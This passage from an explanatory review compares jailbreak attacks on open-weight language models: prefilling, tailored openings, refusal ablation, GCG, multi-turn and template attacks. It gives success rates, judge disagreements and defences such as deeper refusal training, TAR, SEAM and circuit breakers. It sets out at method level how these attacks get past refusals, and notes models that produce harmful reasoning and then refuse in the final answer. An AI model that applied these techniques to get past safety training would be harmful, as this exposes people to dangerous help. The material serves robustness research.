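Prefilling greatly increased harmful answers from models that were good at refusing plain requests. Qwen3-Next Instruct gave a harmful answer to 7% of the requests in 115 plain attempts, but to 87% in five attempts with the best prefilling strategy. Repetition cannot explain the difference, because prefilling had far fewer attempts.

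Repeated asking explains much more of the success on several older models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave at least one harmful answer to 93% of the requests when the researchers simply asked 115 times, and prefilling raised this only to 98%. The any-strategy rate on such models is close to its ceiling with or without prefilling, so the best-strategy rate is more informative. Prefilling raised that rate from 67% to 93%.

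Larger models were no safer. In most families, the any-strategy rate hardly changed with size. Among the July 2025 thinking versions of Qwen3, it rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

The researchers repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT's 313 requests and got broadly similar results. The best strategy succeeded on 86% of requests with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 42% with Qwen3-Next Thinking, and attacks on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning reached 18% with all strategies combined. DeepSeek-R1 was the main exception, because it appeared much more resistant on StrongREJECT than on ClearHarm. Its best-strategy rate fell from 96% on ClearHarm to 67% on StrongREJECT, and the rate for repeated plain requests fell from 83% to 22%.

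### A phrase of agreement is no longer enough

The averages for individual strategies are the clearest sign that some prefills have become weak. Across the six large models, with gpt-oss-120b attacked at its final answer, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and a phrase that also named the task succeeded on 47.1%. The best strategy averaged 73.7%, and the next two were both above 67%.

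All of these rates allow five attempts per request, so the plain-request baseline should too. The best groups of five plain requests in the table average about 16%. On average, a generic phrase of agreement gained the attacker very little over asking five times. A few strategies that distorted the text, for example by reversing words, did about as badly.

Most of the more successful strategies either gave the request false authority or started on the requested content. Struppek and colleagues found that openings that mentioned the topic consistently did better than generic ones. This is probably because a model can continue a brief "yes" in many natural ways, including by refusing, but has fewer natural ways to continue an opening that has already begun the task. Developers may also have trained their models to resist the best-known phrases of agreement, which would make those phrases fail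 without making the models more robust in general. The success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An average over six models also hides large differences between them. Some strategies worked well on one or two models and badly on the rest, so a tester who tried only one such strategy could easily conclude that a vulnerable model was safe.

### Reasoning models and the two judges

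With a reasoning model, an attacker can write the start of either the reasoning or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly attacked the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 thinking models, successful attacks usually produced harmful content almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers counted these responses as successes. When they read some of them, they found well-organised material, often step-by-step instructions or code that looked as if it would work. Anyone running the model locally could read this material.

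gpt-oss-120b was much harder to attack in this way. It usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused, and all 23 strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. But when the researchers kept the model from reasoning first and prefilled its final answer, the rate was 100%. Its resistance evidently depended on the reasoning, which a person with the weights can prevent.

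Qwen3-Next Thinking also did better than most, with attack success rates of 32% for the best strategy and 75% for all strategies combined. These figures depend heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. The next table gives the best strategy's success rate under each judge alone and under both together.

| Model and point of attack | GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
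| Qwen3-Next Thinking, reasoning | 88% | 97% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 91% | 98% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B, final answer | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, reasoning | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 20% | 64% | 17% |

Under either judge alone, the best strategy against Qwen3-Next Thinking was about as effective as the best strategies against Qwen3 14B and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The combined rate is low because a request counted only if both judges passed the same answer, and they often passed different ones. The best strategy under one judge was also not necessarily the best under the other.

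For Qwen3 14B, the judges mostly agreed when the researchers attacked the final answer, but disagreed much more when they attacked the reasoning. A plausible cause is that some responses contain harmful reasoning followed by a refusal, which judges are known to treat inconsistently. However, both judges counted most of the attacks on Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning as successful, so these mixed responses cannot be the whole explanation.

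Struppek and colleagues describe the combined rate as a conservative lower bound. It guards against one judge's false positives, which makes it useful for showing that models are vulnerable. It is less useful for showing that a model is robust, because every harmful answer that either judge misses makes the model look safer. The 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking is therefore too low as an estimate of the share of requests on which an attacker would get help, and only human labels could show by how much. In a manual inspection, the researchers found a few errors in each direction, which did not seem to them to affect the overall trends.

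The finding about gpt-oss-120b's reasoning is better supported, but by less than the 25% suggests. With all strategies combined, the rate was 40% according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 84% according to Qwen3Guard alone.

### Openings written for one model

The researchers did not adapt any of the 23 strategies to a particular model. They then wrote a tailored opening for each of the two more resistant models, based on how that model usually begins its response. To avoid fitting the attack to the evaluation set, they developed the gpt-oss-120b opening using borderline requests from outside it. They did not optimise the wording at length.

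On gpt-oss-120b, the tailored opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests while leaving the model's reasoning stage in place, compared with 17% for the best generic strategy against the reasoning. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailoring raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and a further adjustment raised it to 83.8%.

The low success rate of the 23 generic strategies shows only that those strategies suit the model badly, since it took modest effort to find one that suited it well. The need for that effort still matters, because someone who copies a generic opening from the internet will often fail against gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, at least until someone publishes a better one.

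### What prefilling does to the model's abilities

If an attack makes a model less capable, the model's answers may not be useful even when the attack succeeds. Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefilling has this effect by adding prefills to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They compared average accuracy over five attempts with prefills and five without.

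The model's accuracy depended on whether it could still reason. gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. When the researchers skipped its reasoning and prefilled the final answer, almost every strategy reduced its accuracy by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The strategy with the highest average success rate reduced it by 17.4 points, and the next two most successful strategies reduced it by 37.7 and 33.9. On GPQA Diamond, the model's normal accuracy of 70.3% fell by an average of 14.8 points.

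The tailored opening, which kept the reasoning, lowered the same model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The jailbreak tax on mathematics, as Nikolić and colleagues defined it, was about 5% for the tailored opening and 18% for the best generic strategy. Most of the generic strategy's loss probably came from skipping the reasoning rather than from the inserted words, although the researchers did not report a test that skipped the reasoning without adding a prefill.

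Both Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 with most prefilling strategies, and a few prefills improved their scores slightly. The larger losses came mainly from strategies that disrupted the text, and those strategies seldom overcame refusals. Both models also largely kept their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, though some strategies lowered it.

Mathematics is a demanding test of how much the attack degrades a model's answers. Struppek and colleagues note that many harmful requests depend more on facts than on long reasoning, so a model that has lost half of its mathematical accuracy could still answer them. Most of the requests they tested were of this kind, and they did not try highly specialised technical ones, where the loss of reasoning would matter more. They expect most of the harmful answers to be largely accurate because the same models are accurate on harmless questions,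 which is a reasonable assumption, but they did not check it.

Harmful answers from gpt-oss-120b averaged 2,912 tokens with the tailored opening and 1,754 with the generic strategies. The test's length limit cut off many of the answers produced with the tailored opening. The difference in length is weak evidence that those answers were more useful.

### Training a model to change course

If refusal training affects only the opening, an obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse later as well. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposed doing this with examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. If h₁ … hₖ are the first tokens of a harmful answer and R is a refusal, the training raises

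P(R | x, h₁ … hₖ),

where ordinary refusal training raises only P(R | x). A model trained in this way has practised the situation that a prefill creates. The researchers found that it often became more robust to prefilling and to some other attacks that work through the opening.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from presenting safety training in stages. It compared the staged method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed every token up to position 128 in 200 rejected answers. Total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method on all three models. Between positions 20 and 100, well beyond the usual refusal phrase, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one.

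The staged models also resisted prefilling better, which the paper attributes to the deeper suppression. This explanation fits the mechanism well, since the models still resist an attacker who gets past the opening. But the measurement shows only that the two improvements occurred together, and the staged training may also have changed the models in other ways.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal activations at that point. A simple linear classifier could use these activations to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and it did so better as the answer grew longer. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that a model can internally represent its answer as harmful while it continues to write it, so prefilling may work without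 preventing the model from detecting the harm.

Deeper refusal training is part of the model's parameters, so every downloaded copy includes it, whereas a user can leave out a filter or a check that runs while the model writes. Users can still change the parameters, but the training could make prefilling less attractive than other attacks. If it does, testers should expect attackers to switch.

Testers should also vary the openings when they evaluate such a defence, because a model that has learned to recover from one kind of harmful opening may not recover from another, for the same reason that safety training in general fails on unfamiliar formats.

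### Two of the newest models

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API, and the success rate was between 98% and 100% in every domain.

Only one of the three attacks was a prefill. It succeeded on 99.6% of requests overall and took an attacker about 150 minutes. A prompt that needed no prefilling also reached 99.6%, after about 45 minutes. The third attack, a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes. A suitable prefill therefore works on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but in this test prefilling gave the attacker no measurable advantage over changing the prompt.

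Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine add that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. They do not state how many requests they used, how many times they tried each one, or who or what judged the answers. Because the rates are so close to 100%, the broad conclusion would probably hold with a different judge, but the difference between 99.6% and 100% can't be interpreted without those details.

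Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer still. Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 9 November 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers started each answer with the same short text. The requests concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and the prefill worked in every domain tested.

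The attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro used a fixed text, whereas most of the openings in the February study were written for individual requests. The generic phrase of agreement in that study averaged under 20%. The Kimi result shows that an opening can succeed on nearly all requests without mentioning them, so an attacker can reuse it with no extra effort. Its success rate of "up to" 99.4% is far above the three-quarters threshold in FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, but this is the highest rate, not an average, so other rates in the same test may have been lower.

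Constantin reports that Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Prefilling does not undo this precaution. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material reduced the ability that a jailbreak could expose, but the new model is still far better at exploiting software flaws than Kimi K3, so an equally successful attack could now do more harm.

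### Which prefills have weakened

The best evidence of a change over time comes from running the same test on successive versions of one model. Struppek and colleagues used the same requests, openings and judges to test the original Qwen3 models and the July 2025 thinking versions, and two sizes appear in both groups. The success rate of the best strategy against the reasoning fell from 74% to 26% for the models with 4 billion parameters, and from 53% to 28% for those with 30 billion. The share of requests for which at least one strategy worked fell less, from 92% to 70% for the smaller models and from 90% to 78% for the larger ones.

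Part of this fall again depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard as the only judge, the success rate fell at both model sizes, but with GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the only judge, it fell slightly for the smaller model, from 92% to 84%, and rose slightly for the larger one, from 87% to 91%. The newer models seem to resist generic openings better, but it is hard to say by how much.

Within this family, the versions that answer without reasoning show no such trend. When the researchers prefilled the final answers of the original models, the best strategy reached a success rate of 83% at the smaller size and 87% at the larger. On the July 2025 versions that do not reason, the figures were 77% and 92%.

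Generic openings have therefore become less effective against the reasoning of recent Qwen thinking models, and they are weak against the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. In the February study, the best generic strategy still succeeded on more than 90% of requests against both Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. A bare phrase of agreement is weak on average across the large models. It was probably stronger against early models, given how easily they complied, but none of these studies tested the same phrase on old and new models under the same conditions.

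The tailored attacks rule out the broader claim that prefilling is getting weaker. They also mean that resistance to known openings does not establish resistance to new ones, particularly if a model can learn to notice text it did not write.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Kuo and colleagues' prefill succeeded on 37% of requests to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, while the best of Struppek and colleagues' strategies succeeded on 94% with Llama 3.2 3B. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 strategies with five attempts each, and used different requests and judges, so the gap does not show that one model was safer. The same caution applies to the 92% for Kimi-K2-Thinking in February and the 99.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. To find out whether Moonshot's refusals had become easier or harder to overcome, a tester would have to run the same openings on both models,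 with the same requests, judges and number of attempts, and then put equal effort into tailoring openings to each model.

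## Which attacks do best when several are run on the same models?

In tests on open-weight models, attacks that use more than the prompt, such as refusal ablation, prefilling, or a search guided by the model's token probabilities, have usually had the highest success rates. None of the studies below ran strong versions of all three on the same models. No complete ranking holds across model families, and a new defence or a different implementation can change the order.

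### Refusal ablation against a fixed prefill

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues compared ablation with prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took requests from three public safety datasets, AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails, and judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier. Prefilling got one attempt per request, always with the same opening, which did not mention the request. For ablation, they removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time, at three strengths. This produced 96 edited versions of the 32-layer model, and they counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer.

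They also attacked two versions of the model with defences against harmful fine-tuning. One defence, TAR, simulates several steps of a fine-tuning attack during training, then adjusts the original parameters so that the model would still prefer to refuse after the attack. The other, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Its training lowers

cos(∇L_harmful, ∇L_benign),

the cosine of the angle between two gradients, where L_harmful is the model's error in predicting harmful answers and L_benign is its error on ordinary text. If the cosine is negative, a training step that makes harmful answers likelier also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

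The table gives success rates in percent.

| Requests | Version of the model | No attack | Fixed prefill | Ablation, best of 96 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
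| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

SEAM offered little protection against ablation. Its penalty applies only when someone trains the model, and ablation edits the parameters without training. TAR appears to have done much better, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%. The TAR version also complied with 29% of plain HarmBench requests, about four times the rate of the undefended model.

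The table may also overstate TAR's resistance to ablation. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues report that the same full search on the TAR model succeeded on 77% of HarmBench requests and 68% of AdvBench requests, instead of 33% and 62%. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, because five randomly chosen edits already succeeded on 52% of requests, and trying more edits cannot lower a best-of-N rate. In a separate test on BeaverTails with a different judge, ablation succeeded on 83% of requests to a TAR model, compared with 26% in the table. The judge may not account for the whole difference, because that test also used held-out requests.

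### What ablation achieves with one attempt

Ablation's best-of-96 rate is not comparable to prefilling's one-shot rate. For the two defended models, Kuo and colleagues make the comparison fairer by reporting ablation's success rate with fewer edits, chosen either at random or by how well each had worked on a separate set of validation requests. The full-search figures here conflict with the first table for TAR.

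| Requests | Defence | Fixed prefill | One random edit | One pre-selected edit | Five pre-selected edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | SEAM | 10 | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 27 | 30 | 40 | 56 | 77 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 7 | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 13 | 30 | 47 | 68 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 6 | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 9 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

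A single random edit did no better than the prefill on average. A single pre-selected edit beat the prefill in four of the six rows, twice by more than 50 percentage points, and lost narrowly in the other two. The pre-selected edit is the more realistic test, since anyone with the weights can test edits on a few requests and keep the best one. This selection is not always reliable. On HarmBench with SEAM, the edit that looked best in validation succeeded on only 8% of requests, but the top five together succeeded on 90%.

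Ablation therefore still does better in most cases when the comparison is fairer, but its advantage is much smaller and less consistent. Kuo and colleagues do not report single-edit rates for the undefended model, so it is unclear how much of the 97% came from having 96 attempts. Arditi and colleagues had earlier removed only one direction per model, and their results suggest that one well-chosen edit can be enough.

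Prefilling was also at a disadvantage because the researchers used one generic opening without selecting it for the model. Struppek and colleagues found that openings naming the task did more than twice as well as generic ones.

Ablation again beat prefilling on small undefended models from three families, each with between one and two billion parameters. The full ablation search succeeded on 68% of BeaverTails requests for Llama, 70% for Qwen and 93% for Gemma, while the prefill succeeded on 30%, 27% and 20%. The exception was Qwen with SEAM, where the prefill reached 34% and ablation only 16%, despite its many attempts. That result needs a repeat test before anyone relies on it, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the smallest Llama model with SEAM. It reports the full search's success rate on BeaverTails as 23%, 38% and 43% in three different places, a spread larger than the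 18-point gap on Qwen.

Kuo and colleagues also compared ablation with fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ablation succeeded on 99% of BeaverTails requests and fine-tuning on 76.6%. The fine-tuning attack was fairly mild, since only a tenth of its 1,000 training examples were harmful, and an attacker could use a larger share. The order reversed when the researchers added their own defence, which simulates ablation during training. Ablation's success rate fell to 65%, while fine-tuning's barely changed, at 76.8%.

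### Three easy prefills against GCG

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested prefills that restated the request, which a short program can generate. They ran AdvBench's 520 requests on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They generated one answer per prefill with greedy decoding and used Gemma-3-27B as the judge. For comparison, they ran their own version of GCG on the first 100 requests, optimising a separate string for each.

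In the first version of *Sockpuppetting*, even the weakest of three prefills clearly beat GCG on all three models, and GCG did little better than no attack on Llama and Gemma. Each prefill had only one attempt, so extra attempts do not explain its lead. The revised version combines the three prefills and counts a request as a success if any of them works. The combined rates are 22% on Gemma, 90% on Llama and 99% on Qwen, up to 82 percentage points above GCG. The first version reports 23.1% for a single prefill on Gemma, slightly more than the revised figure for all three, so something in the evaluation must have changed.

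The best prefill also differed between models. Two prefills differed only in punctuation and layout, yet one of them succeeded on nearly every request to Qwen, while no other prefill got far above 60%. The other of the two did better on Llama. Gemma often began to comply and then refused, which is the behaviour deeper refusal training is meant to produce.

These results also help explain the low success rate for prefilling in Kuo and colleagues' experiment. On AdvBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, their fixed opening succeeded 10% of the time, while Dotsinski and Eustratiadis' best opening succeeded 77.1%. The two studies used different judges, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis told theirs to count an answer as compliance even if the model had refused at first. But the judges alone probably don't account for a gap of 67 points. Kuo and colleagues found that ablation beat prefilling, but they tested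 a weak prefill, so their results don't establish whether ablation would beat a good one.

### Was GCG weak, or only this version of it?

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think newer models have probably had better training against conventional jailbreaks, but they acknowledge that their settings may also have contributed. They limited their strings to ten tokens, half the usual length, and allowed the search to stop early if it made no progress.

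The best evidence that their implementation was weak came from an accident in a second experiment, which optimised one string on 25 requests and tested it on another 100. The researchers ran one version of this search with a slightly different target opening. On Qwen, the string optimised for the usual target succeeded on 1% of requests, while the one optimised for the accidental target succeeded on 57%. On Gemma, the string optimised for the accidental target tied for the highest success rate of any attack in the paper, including the prefills. A minor implementation detail could therefore remove prefilling's lead on one of the three models.

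GCG also has real difficulties of its own, as Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, showed with older models. They optimised strings on 25 AdvBench requests, made three strings for each source model or group of models, and let each search run for up to 24 hours. Llama Guard judged one greedy answer per request. To separate the effect of a string from a model's ordinary compliance, they measured

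ΔASR = ASR with the string − ASR without it,

and counted negative values as zero.

On Llama-2-13B-Chat, strings optimised on that model raised the success rate by an average of only 4 points. The searches averaged about 1,730 steps, over three times the 500 in GCG's original experiments, so short searches probably don't explain the small gain. GCG's poor results on Llama and Gemma in *Sockpuppetting* are therefore believable, but how far it fell behind partly reflects one implementation.

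### Why GCG strings rarely transfer

The original GCG experiments suggested that a string optimised on one model would often work on others. Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models from eight families and found that strings usually did not transfer. Strings optimised on the combinations of models that worked best in the original experiments had almost no effect on the six models trained with preference optimisation. Strings did not even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat.

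The researchers reproduced several of the original transfer results when they copied the earlier set-up. They concluded that the earlier work reached a different answer mainly because it tested a narrower range of models.

Models trained to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack than models with preference training. After 100 steps of optimisation, attack strings had raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on most of the imitation-only models, but had not raised it at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, which had preference training. On plain requests, some of the weaker models had looked nearly as safe as these two. The training method does not fully explain the difference, however. When Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways on the same dataset, the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the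 preference-trained version may have been too small or trained on too little data.

### The same text in the prompt and in the answer

GCG and prefilling differ in both the text they add and where they add it. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of position by placing the same text either at the end of the prompt or at the start of the answer. A second model wrote this text to imitate the beginning of a cooperative chain of reasoning. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of requests including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They generated one response per prompt and scored it by the majority verdict of nine Qwen3Guard classifications.

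When the models answered directly, a stronger version of the text raised the average success rate by 5.0 percentage points at the end of the prompt and by 41.4 points at the start of the answer. When the models reasoned first, the increases were 2.8 and 34.6 points. The words were the same, so the difference must come from their position. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that one kind of attack beats another across many model families, but it applies only to text of this type, because a prompt attack can also use a role-play or an unusual format that would make no sense as the start of an answer.

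The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a success. Li and colleagues counted a response if either its reasoning or its final answer was unsafe. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, attacks on nine reasoning models had an average success rate of 11.8% with the text in the prompt and 32.5% with the text at the start of the response. For final answers alone, the averages were 8.5% and 16.6%, so starting the response with the text still worked about twice as well, but much of its advantage was in the reasoning. Li and colleagues also found that their judge sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it.

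The benefit of prefilling also varied greatly between models. On Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, prefilling raised the success rate from 0.6% to as much as 96.5%. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the SorryBench rate was 5.8% with the prefill text in the prompt and 10.5% with it in the response. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests when it answered directly, but to none when it reasoned first, even with the stronger prefill.

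Li and colleagues also ranked 56 ready-made jailbreaks on eight of the models. Role-plays, prompts that tried to override the model's instructions, and published GCG strings did best overall. One old role-play template succeeded on every request to four models from different families. But encoded requests did unexpectedly well on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where they raised the success rate to 4.4 times its previous level.

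The good result for GCG strings seems to contradict Meade and colleagues, but selection probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues used strings from existing collections of transfer attacks, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged over newly optimised strings, including the failures. A few strings can transfer well even if most do not. An attacker can copy one that does, but a researcher who runs GCG from scratch will probably not find another easily.

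### Thirteen attacks on five open models

Xu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of attacks that work through the prompt. They ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 HarmBench requests and each attack's original settings, and capped conversations at 20 turns. GPT-4o was the main judge, Llama Guard provided a second verdict, and people settled disagreements. The results compare the attacks as complete methods, without giving each the same number of attempts. They did not test prefilling, fine-tuning, refusal ablation or GCG.

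ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate across all ten models, at 66.6%. It uses a language model to reword a request and hide it in an ordinary-looking task. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, averaged 61.4%, and LLM-Adaptive, which uses token probabilities to search for text to add to a template, averaged 57.7%.

However, only five of the ten models are open, and the attacks rank differently on those. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the attacks. GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters existing jailbreak templates.

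| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 96 | 97 | 91 | 99 | 95 |
| ReNeLLM | 82 | 66 | 91 | 86.5 | 81 |
| ActorBreaker | 79.5 | 68 | 76 | 69.5 | 64.5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 87.5 | 23 | 85 | 88.5 | 56 |
| PAIR | 51 | 37 | 79.5 | 54 | 80 |
| Best-of-N | 20 | 11 | 23 | 38 | 10 |

LLM-Adaptive had the highest success rate on every open model, with a tie on Mistral-7B, and averaged 95.6%. To check whether the models had learned HarmBench's requests in training, Xu and colleagues also wrote a new set with little overlap. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 94% to 98% of the new requests on the same five models and again beat every other attack. The result held across four model families, although all five models are now old. On the closed models o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same attack never exceeded 8% on either set. Xu and colleagues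 attribute this to better safety training. Access may also matter, because anyone running an open model can read its token probabilities, while hosted services often withhold them.

The order below first place was unstable. GPTFuzzer ranked second on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 but ninth on Llama-3-8B, and its success rate on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% on HarmBench to 12% on the new requests. The paper also gives two different figures for some results. For Mistral-7B on HarmBench, PAIR's success rate is 79.5% in one place and 96% in another, and Best-of-N's is 23% and 46%. These differences are large enough to change the order in the middle of the ranking.

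Best-of-N may have come last on these models more because of the test conditions than because of the attack itself. Xu and colleagues set every model's temperature to 0.1, which makes its answers nearly deterministic, and Best-of-N benefits from random variation.

Defences changed even the top of the ranking. Xu and colleagues tested five of them on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured each one's effect as

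(ASR without the defence − ASR with it) / ASR without it.

Circuit breakers reduced LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Llama-3-8B by 90% but ActorBreaker's by 24%. Given the rates in the table, these reductions would leave LLM-Adaptive with a success rate of about 10% and ActorBreaker with about 51%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results with Crescendo suggest the same weakness in circuit breakers.

The effects of a classifier that reads the model's internal activations varied even more between attacks. It completely stopped most of the attacks on Llama-3-8B but reduced ActorBreaker's success rate by only 46%. Anyone running the model can also leave the classifier out.

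### Single prompts against conversations

The multi-turn attack did not do best in Xu and colleagues' tests of undefended open models, but other testers have presented multi-turn attacks as much stronger. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco (2025) tested eight open-weight models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
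|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks on every model, averaging 64.2% compared with 13.1%. But the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. The single-turn test used 1,024 prompts from a private collection and allowed one attempt at each. The multi-turn test used 499 conversations about 96 other harmful goals, and the attacker could adjust its approach over an average of five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, was both the attacker and the judge of whether each conversation had succeeded. The 51-point average gap therefore includes the effects of different requests,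 more attempts and possibly a lenient judge.

Xu and colleagues' results are a better guide to whether conversation helps, because they tested every attack on the same goals with the same judges. On the five open models, ActorBreaker, which uses a conversation, averaged 71.5%. LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM, which send the harmful request in a single prompt, both scored higher. Conversational attacks work well against many models, but they don't always beat a well-developed single prompt.

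The Cisco results also show that the models' ranking can depend on the attack. Attacks on Gemma 3 1B had the fourth-highest success rate with single prompts and the lowest with conversations. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma was by far the smallest model and may have been less able to follow a long conversation to its harmful goal. Phi-4 tied for the lowest rate with single prompts, yet more than half of the conversational attacks on it succeeded.

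None of the five conversational strategies that Chang and colleagues tried was best on every model. Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts did best on Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, while gradual escalation narrowly led on Qwen3-32B. Responding to refusals by reframing the request was the best strategy on Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 1B but the worst on the other three models. That makes sense, because reframing helps most against models that refuse often. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, because with about 100 conversations per strategy on each model, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points.

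### What changes the order

Some partial rankings hold across families. Ablation beat a generic prefill on every undefended model that Kuo and colleagues tested, LLM-Adaptive did best on all five open models that Xu and colleagues tested, and text at the start of an answer worked better on average than the same text in the prompt. The studies used different requests, judges and budgets, so their results cannot be combined into a single ranking. In particular, they do not show whether ablation, a tailored prefill or a probability-guided search would do best on a current large model.

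Many of the exceptions arise because training against one type of attack lowers its success rate and leaves another as the most successful. Kuo and colleagues' defence against ablation made fine-tuning the better attack, and circuit breakers gave conversations the same advantage. Reasoning before answering seems to weaken prefilling in a similar way in the gpt-oss models. Other exceptions result from the researchers' choices, such as the wording of a prefill or the target of a GCG search, and are weak evidence about the models.

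An attacker with the weights can try several attacks and keep whichever works, so they don't need to know in advance which will do best. Hossain and colleagues tested models this way in TamperBench, scoring each one by whichever attack did the most harm.

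## What does a successful attack cost?

A template attack on a small open-weight model costs about a cent of computing per request. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, a very large open-weight model, costs an experienced team roughly $1,200, and after that the only cost is running the model. For hosted models, FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that finding a universal jailbreak would cost between $58 and more than $14,000, depending on the model.

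These prices cover different things, and many researchers measure an attacker's effort in queries, floating-point operations (FLOPs) or hours of expert time instead of money. An attack that needs little of one can need a lot of another.

### Queries

A query, or target call, gets one answer from the model under attack. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare black-box attacks at an equal number of queries. All these attacks query the target, but only some use a second model. Anyone can count queries, even on a closed model whose size is secret. Queries are also scarce on hosted services, because companies limit how fast users can send them and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones.

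Query limits matter much less for open-weight models. Someone running a downloaded model can send as many queries as the hardware allows and has no account to lose.

He and colleagues report the success rate at each budget together with the average number of calls,

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

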